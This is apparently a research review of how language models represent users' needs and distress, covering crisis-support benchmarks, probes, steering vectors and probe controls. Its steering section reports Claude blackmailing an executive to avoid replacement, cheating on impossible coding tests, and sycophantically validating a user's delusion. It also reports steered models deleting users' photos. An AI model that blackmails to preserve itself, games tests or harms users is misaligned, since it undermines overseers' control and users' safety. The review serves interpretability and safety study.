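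How far this applies to needs depends on the need. Mara's need for food is a fact about her body and would exist even if she had no concept of nutrition. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C centuries before anyone knew what it was. For needs like these, a system doesn't have to find the counterpart of something in the person's own model, and using that model might even mislead it.

Belonging is closer to the cases that worry Wentworth, because it depends partly on what a person counts as acceptance. Two people may get the same number of invitations, and only one may feel that they belong. Jonas could also be mistaken about why his team left without him. If they thought he was in a meeting, he may need an explanation more than an invitation. We can't tell whether his need is met from the facts about lunch alone or from his feelings alone.

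For both kinds of need, researchers can mistake an estimate for the need itself. A probe trained on labels from people's own reports, as in Zhu and colleagues' study, can at best learn what people *think* they need. If the labels come from actions, as in the story dataset, the probe learns only about needs that lead to action. Wentworth makes a similar point about values, arguing that behaviour depends on a person's estimates and so can't reveal where those estimates are wrong.

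He does not think the problem is hopeless. Some of the things people think about, such as trees, correspond to patterns that even an alien with a very different model of the world could discover, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Food and sleep are plausibly such patterns, since going without them has similar effects on most people. A commenter on the post objects to looking for a general rule that matches one model's concepts to another's. The commenter argues that people already have ways of revising what they care about when a concept doesn't fit the world, and that a system should learn which of these revisions they would endorse. For Jonas, this would mean asking what he would still want from his team once he knew why they had left without him.

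## Do chatbots recognise a need for help when the setting changes?

A month after losing her job, a woman might write to a chatbot, "I've given my cat to a neighbour and paid back everyone I owe. How do I close a bank account?" She may be moving abroad, or she may be planning to end her life. A chatbot that responds well to "I want to die" could still miss the possible danger in her message. It could also notice the danger when she gives these details in one message but miss it when they are spread over forty. Benchmarks of crisis support test some of these changes, but they score what chatbots write, so they measure recognition only when it shows in a reply.

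### Recognising a crisis in one message

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) distinguished six kinds of mental health crisis: suicidal ideation (thoughts of wanting to die), self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They drew 2,046 test messages from 12 public datasets, including forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. Four experts and three language models labelled another 206 messages.

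GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with the experts, with an average kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.55 among the experts themselves. The paper doesn't give accuracy for each category, but it reports which categories people and models confused. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another expert chose "no crisis" 50% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 42% of the time. For risk-taking, the figures were 36% and 52%, but these may come from very few cases because risk-taking made up only 1% of the test messages.

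The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini label the test messages and rate the replies of five chatbots, including its own, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Chatbot | Average rating, all messages | Average rating, suicidal ideation | Harmful replies, suicidal ideation | Harmful replies, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.94 | 4.93 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 4.84 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
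| Grok-4-fast | 4.75 | 4.48 | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4.72 | 4.33 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.55 | 3.67 | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The overall averages overstate how well the chatbots respond to crises, because 60% of the messages were labelled "no crisis" and replies to those nearly always got top marks. On the crisis messages alone, GPT-4o-mini's average falls to about 3.9, and Grok's share of harmful replies rises from 2.8% to about 6.4%.

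The ratings could also hide missed crises, because GPT-4o-mini rated each reply using the label it had given the message. If it labelled the woman's message "no crisis", it would apply a rule that rewards relevant answers and penalises assuming a crisis. A chatbot that only explained how to close a bank account could then get a 5. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues still report that all five chatbots handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, but these ratings probably understate the problem.

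### From forum posts to conversations

Each chatbot in that study received one message and no history. When the source was a longer conversation, the researchers joined the user's messages into one and left out the other party's messages. The results therefore don't show whether a chatbot would recognise the same crisis during a real conversation.

General health benchmarks have a similar gap. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. Only 73 explicitly mentioned suicidal ideation. Of these, 62 came from stories people posted on medical forums and 9 from the newer benchmarks, which consist of simulated dialogues and questions about data from wearable devices. About 92% of the 18,707 questions were single messages.

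Nine conversations are too few to support a general claim. Even if a chatbot handled all nine well, its failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 28% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Success on all 62 forum posts would lower that bound to about 5%, but only for forum posts. A benchmark that combines the two consists mostly of forum posts, so it mainly measures how a chatbot handles someone who tells the whole story at once. In a conversation, the story comes out in pieces, and the chatbot's replies affect what the person says next.

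Rajkomar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks provide too little evidence to tell whether chatbots do worse in conversation. Their analysis leaves out specialised mental health benchmarks, so it doesn't show that nobody has tested chatbots on crisis conversations.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides much more of this evidence. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations, in 23 subcategories such as suicide planning, grief, psychosis and masked distress. They set about ten criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply gives the number of the US crisis line, and weighted them by importance. A reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns. If a conversation had three criteria with weights of 18, 12 and 10, a reply that met the first two would score 30/40, or 75%.

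A panel of three language models judged whether the replies of 25 chatbots met the criteria, and its judgments agreed with clinicians' slightly better than clinicians' agreed with one another's. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, the median was 71.4%, and Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest at 41.2%. Longer replies tended to meet more criteria. Muse Spark, whose median reply was 747 words compared with 320 across all the chatbots, fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a reply needs more words to include a safety plan.

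Every conversation in *DistressBench* involves someone in distress, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. A chatbot that offered the crisis line to everyone, including people asking for a recipe, would not score any lower for doing so.

### When the user doesn't say it directly

In 165 of the 718 conversations, the user's distress is only implicit. Rein and colleagues don't report chatbots' scores for these separately, and readers can't work them out from the overall scores. An overall score of 71.5%, almost exactly the median, could come from a chatbot that scored 71.5% on both explicit and implicit distress, or from one that scored 80% on explicit distress and 43% on implicit distress.

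Clinicians agreed on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress 79% of the time when the distress was implicit and 74% of the time when it was explicit, so subtle messages don't explain the low agreement on this question. The researchers attribute it to the criteria, which didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it.

Testing whether chatbots recognise implicit distress also requires innocent versions of the same messages. The woman could write that she has given away her cat, repaid her debts and wants to close her account because she starts a job in Lisbon next month. A chatbot that responds to both versions with a crisis line has probably learned to associate closing accounts with suicide. One that asks how she is doing after the original message, but explains the bank's procedure after the innocent one, has used the context.

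### From the first message to a long conversation

In *DistressBench*, chatbots scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns. The two sets contain different conversations, and those with several turns may be harder or have more demanding criteria, so the lower score doesn't establish that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on. The conversations with several turns are also short, and nearly all have only three user messages.

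The scoring rule could also explain some of the difference. The panel scored only the final reply, so a chatbot that gave the crisis line in its first reply and didn't repeat it lost credit. Counting a criterion as met if *any* reply met it changed 13.5% of the verdicts in a sample of these conversations, almost always in the chatbot's favour. That would be enough to explain a gap of this size, although this looser rule would also give chatbots more chances to succeed in longer conversations. Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline directly by having clinicians rate the safety of each reply, but dropped the ratings because the clinicians agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.03).

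Testers also tried to get Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to behave badly in 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure, in 15 conversations, was going along with a user in crisis instead of intervening. These results show that persistent users can usually get the model to fail, but not whether it did worse at message 40 than at message 4, because the testers labelled whole conversations.

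The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say in the quoted passage how often this happens.

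In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates to ChatGPT for cases in which signs of risk are subtle or emerge over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant found a 39% improvement in safe responses for suicide and self-harm and a 52% improvement for harm to others. These figures come from a developer testing its own product, and they are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If 39% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 83% or from 10% to 14%.

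The article mentions "safety summaries", which raters scored 4.34 out of 5 for relevance. If these carry warning signs forward from earlier messages, the improvement may come from giving the model that information again, which wouldn't show that its activations represent the user's state more reliably. Zhang and Zhong found that some trace of a user's emotion can remain readable for hundreds of tokens, but forty exchanges can run to many thousands of tokens.

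A cleaner test would put the same message from the woman after zero, ten and forty exchanges on harmless topics. A drop in performance would then be due to the length of the conversation. Adding her earlier mentions of debt and the cat would instead test whether the chatbot can combine signs that are far apart.

### Support for autonomy, competence and relatedness

Giving someone a crisis line may keep them safe without meeting their other needs. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* rated chatbots' support for three of these other needs, using simulated relatives of people who had just received a dementia diagnosis. GPT-4.1 played all seven relatives, and GPT-5.4 rated the chatbots. The table shows the average ratings for support and then frustration, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

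| Chatbot | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 / 1.1 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 4.5 / 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 1.3 | 5.9 / 1.1 | 5.1 / 1.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.8 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 2.9 | 3.9 / 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 / 1.1 | 5.1 / 1.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

Mistral gave the least support and caused the most frustration for every need. It also started solving problems too early about four times per conversation, compared with once or less for the other chatbots. Solving problems too early could make someone feel less competent. But GPT-5.4 both counted these lapses and rated the needs, so the link between the two may partly reflect one model's criteria for good advice.

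Because both the help-seekers and the rater were models, the study can't show whether the advice met anyone's needs. A simulated relative may sound more capable after a reply just because it picks up the chatbot's wording. The researchers raise this concern about their measures of emotion, and it is more pressing because the only fall in stress that remained significant after correction for multiple tests occurred when GPT-4.1 advised relatives also played by GPT-4.1.

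The sample was also small. Each chatbot had seven conversations, and the seven relatives had only five personalities between them, because two personalities appeared twice with a different age or gender. All seven relatives faced the same event. The ratings are useful for comparing how these chatbots talk to a distressed relative, but they don't show that a chatbot would support the same needs after a bereavement or a job loss.

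### Recognising distress without responding well

Chatbots often recognise a crisis but don't fully direct the user to help. In *DistressBench*, 35.3% of replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis missed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. For the best chatbot, the figure was 15.9%. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% did suggest some kind of human help, so the replies were usually incomplete rather than useless. Rein and colleagues cite a similar result from Bentley and colleagues, who used a different test on ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting suicide risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care.

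In these failures, the replies show that the chatbot recognised the crisis, so missing it can't be the cause. When a chatbot doesn't acknowledge any distress, the cause is harder to identify. The model may not have represented the distress, or it may have represented it and still replied poorly.

The model may not have been responsible for some of the replies. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34% for conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but under 1% for those about planning suicide. In 46 conversations, the empty replies came at the same points in all three runs, even though the model's normal replies varied. Rein and colleagues conclude that a fixed filter probably caused the empty replies, though they couldn't tell whether it belonged to the provider or to the service they used to reach the model. Empty replies scored zero, but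 they are not evidence of what the model's activations encoded.

The researchers also tested whether the chatbots could tell a better reply from a worse one. They paired a chatbot's own reply with one that met a criterion the first had failed, and asked the chatbot which was better. In a separate condition, they revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. Most of the lost weight (85%) came from criteria that a chatbot could apply correctly, even though it didn't prefer the reply that met them. Only 4% came from criteria it couldn't apply.

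This suggests that the chatbots' standards for a good reply differed from the clinicians'. It is weaker evidence that they had recognised the user's state, because a criterion such as "recognises that this could be a suicide attempt" reveals the danger. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, test identification and response separately by asking models to classify crises in one task and reply to them in another. This has a similar problem, because asking a model to classify a crisis prompts it to look for one, which an ordinary message doesn't.

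A good reply doesn't prove recognition either, since Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that chatbots relied heavily on formulaic ones.

Comparing a probe's reading with the reply in the same conversation would help to separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues had the material for such a comparison with gender, which their probes could read from conversations where the chatbot declined to state it. For distress, there are four possible outcomes:

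| | Reply acknowledges the distress | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the distress | The reply may depend on what the probe reads | The information is readable, but the reply doesn't show it |
| Probe doesn't detect it | The reply may be formulaic, or the probe may have missed the information | The model may not represent the distress, or the probe may have missed it |

Llama 4 Maverick would be a good model to start with, because its weights are public and its replies met only 20% of the criteria for recognising distress. A researcher could train a probe on other conversations and apply it to activations from the user's messages, because activations just before a reply partly reflect the reply's tone. The test would also need harmless conversations with similar vocabulary, where a probe responding only to words like "pills" would raise false alarms. If the probe detected distress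 in most of the conversations where Maverick's replies ignored it, the model's main problem would probably be how it responds. If the probe also missed the distress in those conversations but worked well on others, it would be more likely that Maverick doesn't represent the distress.

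## Does changing a state's representation change behaviour in new situations?

Even if a probe detected distress in the conversations where Llama 4 Maverick's replies didn't address it, we wouldn't know whether strengthening the model's representation of distress would change those replies. A researcher could test this by steering the model with a distress direction while it processes the message from the woman who gave away her cat and wants to close her bank account, then checking whether the reply includes a question about her safety.

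Even if adding a direction v to a model's activations changes its behaviour in a new situation, the effect may have little to do with the user's state. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation with a vector for that token, u. Adding αv to that activation changes the token's score by about α(u·v). If this change is large for "sorry", the chatbot will apologise more often whatever the user's state. Changes in the chatbot's actions are therefore better evidence than changes in its tone that the direction represents the user's state.

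The size of the push also matters. Researchers often state it as a fraction of the average length of an activation. A push of 0.05 at right angles to an activation of that length turns it by about 3 degrees, and one of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees. The larger push may put the model in a condition that no ordinary text produces. It may also damage other abilities, so the model might ignore a warning because it can barely follow the prompt rather than because it has become reckless.

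### Choosing between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities, then used its choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

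The researchers then steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons before steering would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 vectors, the steering effects correlated at 0.85 with the correlations the researchers had measured before steering.

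These figures come from a very high steering strength of 0.5. Across the 64 activities, activations of the "blissful" vector ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, steering shifted the activations by about eight times that range.

Some of the change in Claude's preferences under steering could come from Claude no longer recognising what it was choosing. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description of the same activity was about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model.

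The experiment also shows that a probe could predict Claude's choices from late layers, where steering hardly changed them. The correlations with preference were about the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The effects may also reflect valence more than particular emotions. Vectors for emotions that a language model rated as more pleasant tended to predict preferences better, with a correlation of 0.76.

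### Desperation, blackmail and impossible code

The experiments on misconduct used much smaller steering strengths, between −0.1 and 0.1. In one, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company, and learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, Claude has to write a function that passes a set of tests, one of which requires summing a list impossibly fast. It can admit that it can't meet the requirement, or cheat with a shortcut that works only on lists like those in the tests.

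| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is unpleasant doesn't by itself explain the blackmail results either. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations.

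The blackmail rates come from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version didn't blackmail anyone because it was too aware that the scenario was a test, so these figures don't show how desperation would affect it. Blackmail can also fall because behaviour gets worse. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, partly because Alex, when very angry, told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with.

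Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. The pattern was fairly consistent across the tasks.

These tasks are also the best evidence that the vectors do more than promote related words. In Sofroniew and colleagues' example of steering toward "desperate", the model cheats with no sign of desperation in its text. Steering away from "calm" did show in the text, which included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

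### From stories to the assistant's conduct

The researchers built the "desperate" vector from short stories about people who, for instance, can't pay the rent or don't make the national team. They then used it, without refitting, on an AI assistant that was writing code. This is a demanding form of transfer because the character, setting and behaviour had all changed, yet the vector still had an effect consistent with desperation. It also didn't seem to carry over the content of the stories. When someone asked a steered Claude "What just happened?", it replied that the conversation had only just begun.

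We can't tell how much of the effect carried over to the new setting, though, without a second "desperate" vector built from transcripts of the assistant at work.

The results show that Claude's behaviour depends on a representation of desperation, but not that Claude uses this representation when the user is desperate. A more direct test would steer only on the words of the user's message, as the preference test did with activities, and check whether Claude offered more help.

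The sycophancy experiments are more relevant here because they examine how Claude treats a troubled user. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users inappropriately. Steering away from them reduced the inappropriate agreement but made Claude harsher.

In one case, a user believes their paintings predict disasters and is now scared to paint. Without steering, Claude politely disagreed and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered with the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, it told the user not to fear their gift. With the "calm" vector at −0.1, it swore and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Adding the "loving" vector therefore didn't make the response better suited to the user's needs.

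### Changing how a model appraises an event

If emotions follow from appraisals, changing a model's appraisal of an event should change the emotion it infers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* tests this with crowd-enVENT, a dataset in which writers named their emotions and rated their own appraisals. For each appraisal, such as pleasantness or whether someone else was responsible, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the writer's rating.

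Probes for related appraisals overlap, so pushing along one also changes the others. To avoid this, they removed from each probe's vector everything that the other appraisals' vectors could account for:

z_a = v_a − (projection of v_a onto the space spanned by the other appraisal vectors)

Suppose there are only two vectors, (1, 1) for pleasantness and (0, 1) for control. Projecting the pleasantness vector onto the control vector gives (0, 1), and subtracting that from the pleasantness vector leaves z = (1, 0). Adding z raises the pleasantness score by 1 and doesn't change the control score.

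Strengthening the representation of pleasantness at layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B produced more answers of joy and pride, and weakening it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. Strengthening the representation of someone else's responsibility increased anger, and weakening it increased guilt. Appraisal theory predicts these changes. The effect of combining pleasantness with someone else's responsibility is unclear, because the paper's text reports pride and no joy, while a figure caption reports an increase in joy.

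The appraisal probes worked best near the final layers, but steering had no effect in late layers and gave implausible results in early ones. In ten models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers patched activations at the last token between texts about different emotions. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream at about layer 10 or later transferred the emotion label. This suggests that the answer was largely determined by then, so changing an appraisal later had little effect.

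Success in the last layers is unsurprising, because the residual stream there contains the answer. Copying only the attention output is more informative, and it worked mainly at layers 9 to 11, where the model apparently gathers emotional information from the text. A control task with a similar format but a question about syntax depended on other layers.

The only behaviour these tests measure is naming an emotion, which is much narrower than giving advice. The researchers also used only texts that the model had labelled correctly, and steered the appraisals in one very small model. They caution that the appraisals may correlate with emotions in the model without causing them.

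### Emotional replies to new scenarios

Steering can also make a model express an emotion that nothing in the prompt calls for. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that work regardless of context. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday scenarios without emotion words, each with a good, neutral and bad outcome. They then told Llama 3.2 3B to reply to each of the 480 descriptions six times, expressing a different emotion each time. To remove the effect of the situation, they subtracted the average activation over the six replies from the activation for each reply. They then averaged the results for each emotion to get its direction.

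They tested the resulting directions on the same number of new descriptions, without instructing the model to be emotional. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply's tone matched the target.

| Emotion | Success on new descriptions |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 99.6% |
| Fear | 96.9% |
| Sadness | 96.0% |
| Disgust | 93.8% |
| Anger | 93.3% |
| Surprise | 67.7% |

Wang and colleagues raised the average from 91.2% to 99.65% by adding the signal only to the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to each emotion, which they call emotion circuits. Switching off these components weakened the emotion's representation much more than switching off random ones.

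The same procedure produced both sets of descriptions, although Wang and colleagues call the new set out-of-domain. The test therefore shows that the directions work on new events, but it doesn't show whether they work on new kinds of text. A direction could also score well on this measure just by promoting the right words, since an exclamation such as "Whoa?!" is enough to make a reply sound surprised. The circuits produced angry replies to good news 98.75% of the time, so they override the situation instead of helping the model to interpret it.

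The method didn't work as well on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model harder to steer toward negative emotions. However, Qwen expressed each emotion 84 to 96% of the time when instructed to, so safety training hadn't stopped it from expressing negative ones. A poor choice of layers or steering strength might also explain the failure.

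### A pain direction that changes choices but not reports

Tagliabue and colleagues used their pain direction to test models' actions instead of their tone. They based the test on studies of whether animals in pain will take painkillers. Qwen 2.5 models, some of them fine-tuned, chose between two buttons. One button might delete the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Models steered with the pain direction chose the harmful button in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering.

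General damage to the model again seems an unlikely explanation. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 69% of factual questions correctly with steering and 68.5% without. Steering with random directions of the same length, or with a fear direction, led to far fewer harmful choices. Steering with a sadness direction did lead to harmful choices when the other button did nothing, but much less often when the other button had a harmless effect.

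The steered models chose the harmful button even when it offered them nothing. When told to press one of two buttons, the 32B model chose a harmful deletion over a harmless one 94% of the time. This confirmed that the direction affects behaviour, but it cast doubt on the idea that the direction works like pain. If it did, we might expect a model to do harm mainly when doing so promised relief. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it motivates escape.

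*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a single-author preprint, examines whether models can report this state. It puts the original dose at about 0.6, twelve times the dose that raised Claude's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Three open-weight models, two of them also tested in a fine-tuned version, worked on neutral tasks while the direction was active. They then chose whether they had experienced pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push or nothing.

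A steered model might recognise pain just from rereading its own gloomy answer, so a control gave it the same answer with no direction active. In 106 of 108 emotion conditions in the smaller models, the model never named the injected emotion with the direction active unless it also named it from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name the pain in any of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference at about the original dose, and at most 1.9% of reports named pain.

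A linear probe could still tell pain from sadness just before the report, so the information was present. The pain direction also strongly affected behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the user's photos instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80 to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29% under sadness. After a little more training, the 7B and 8B models reported the pain correctly on every new task, but models trained to report some states rarely recognised others.

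A direction can change one behaviour greatly and leave another almost untouched. A researcher who tested only the reports would have concluded that the models don't use the direction. It would be just as easy to infer too much from a success, since changing a chatbot's tone wouldn't show that its advice would change too.

The steered text also gives little evidence that the direction represents pain in the ordinary sense. When models completed "I feel:" at the original dose, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". Some of these words appeared in lists like "a) Guilty b) Happy", which look more like disrupted text than a description of a state. None of 160 completions at any dose mentioned physical pain.

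### What an average effect can hide

Most of these results are averages, and a vector with a good average may still push many inputs the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this early on. They tested vectors for 40 behaviours and traits, such as sycophancy, in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option displayed the trait. For each question, the researchers measured

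m = score of the option with the trait − score of the other option

and calculated how much m rose for each unit of steering. If it rose by 3 on half the questions and fell by 1 on the other half, the average would be a rise of 1, and the vector would seem to work. For several of the 40 datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

Part of this variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the option with the trait was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Balancing a feature in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting vector will be independent of it.

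Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They divided the effect of the original vector by the effect of a vector built in the new setting, a comparison that the experiments on Claude didn't make. Vectors that worked well in the original setting mostly kept working, but they were less effective on average, and some failed under reasonable changes to the prompt. Transfer was better when the model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't show on its own.

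None of these traits is an emotion, and both models are old, but the finding is still a reason to be more cautious about the 72% blackmail rate, which comes from a single scenario, than about the results from seven coding tasks.

### Reading and steering favour different directions

Choosing a better probe won't necessarily make steering more reliable. A formula for the directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared helps to explain why:

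w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ contains the variances and covariances within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the noise matters. In the two-entry example from the beginning, where the difference of means was (1, 0) and the best classifier was (1, −0.8), this works out as

w_λ ∝ (1, −0.8/(1 + λ))

Setting λ = 0 gives the best classifier, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), and the second entry approaches zero as λ grows. For both truthfulness and sentiment, smaller values of λ worked better for detection and larger values worked better for steering, even when the two tests used matched texts.

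The plain difference of means didn't always steer best, either. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56% more strongly, but the advantage shrank or disappeared with matched texts. The emotion and pain vectors are all based on differences of means, the end of the range that suits steering. The appraisal vectors come from probe weights, so a difference of means might have steered better.

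Probes also tended to transfer between models better than steering effects did, and the two kinds of transfer require different calculations. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, multiplying a steering direction from A by M gives the corresponding direction in B. A probe scores an activation instead of changing it, so using A's probe on B requires a separate map that converts B's activations into A's.

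Part of the advantage for probes could come from how the study measures success, because AUROC compresses differences near the top of its scale and the steering measures don't have the same ceiling. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the transferred probe has 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 89% of the original's margin above chance (0.40 of 0.45). But if the scores follow bell curves, the distance between the two groups, relative to their spread, is 78% of the distance with the original probe.

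Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards saying "I don't know" on trivia questions. Steering made a model abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where it was wrong and gave varying answers when asked repeatedly, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it kept giving the same wrong answer. If distress works similarly, steering a chatbot towards concern might help with messages it already treats as ambiguous, but might do little for the woman with the bank account if the model firmly treats her message as a question about banking.

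## Which ways of building and testing a probe lead to better transfer?

A probe for loneliness could score highly by detecting loneliness, by detecting the topic of a message, or by memorising its training data. Baselines and controls help distinguish these possibilities before anyone tries the probe in a new setting. The training data and fitting method affect how well the probe works in that setting.

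### What would the probe score without the state?

The majority baseline always gives the most common answer. If 70% of the messages in a dataset come from people who aren't lonely, its accuracy is 70%, so a probe with 72% accuracy has learned very little. Another baseline is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which shows how well the same procedure does when the labels have nothing to do with the texts. Both baselines are worth running. In the film recommender, for example, the probe for users' tastes beat the shuffled-label probe but not the majority baseline.

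Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" had the same arbitrary label wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

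selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could have achieved much of its score by memorising words. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

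*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language, because they give "love" the same label every time, although it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A bigger problem for human states is that high selectivity doesn't rule out shortcuts, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. A probe that only detects the word "lonely" would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

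Messages also rarely repeat, so the usual concern is features that do, such as topics or writers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for early positions in the reasoning. One control gives each position a random label to measure how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels.

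Shuffling labels within each topic can show whether a probe has learned anything beyond the topic. Suppose half the messages are about break-ups and half are about holidays, and lonely people wrote 80% of the break-up messages and 20% of the holiday ones. A probe that detects only the topic would be right 80% of the time. If we shuffled all the labels together, a control probe trained on the shuffled labels would score about 50%, so the real probe would look 30 points better than chance. If we shuffled the labels within each topic, the control probe would also score about 80%, which would show that the real probe has learned nothing beyond the topic.

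Simple baselines also matter in transfer tests. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets or film-review sentences to correct a model's sentiment judgements, then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. Classifiers that used emotion vectors improved on the model's own answers but didn't consistently beat classifiers that used only the model's preference for "positive" over "negative", so the gain may have had little to do with emotion.

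### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes a property from activations so that a researcher can check what depended on it. *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

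new h = h − Δμ × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δμ)

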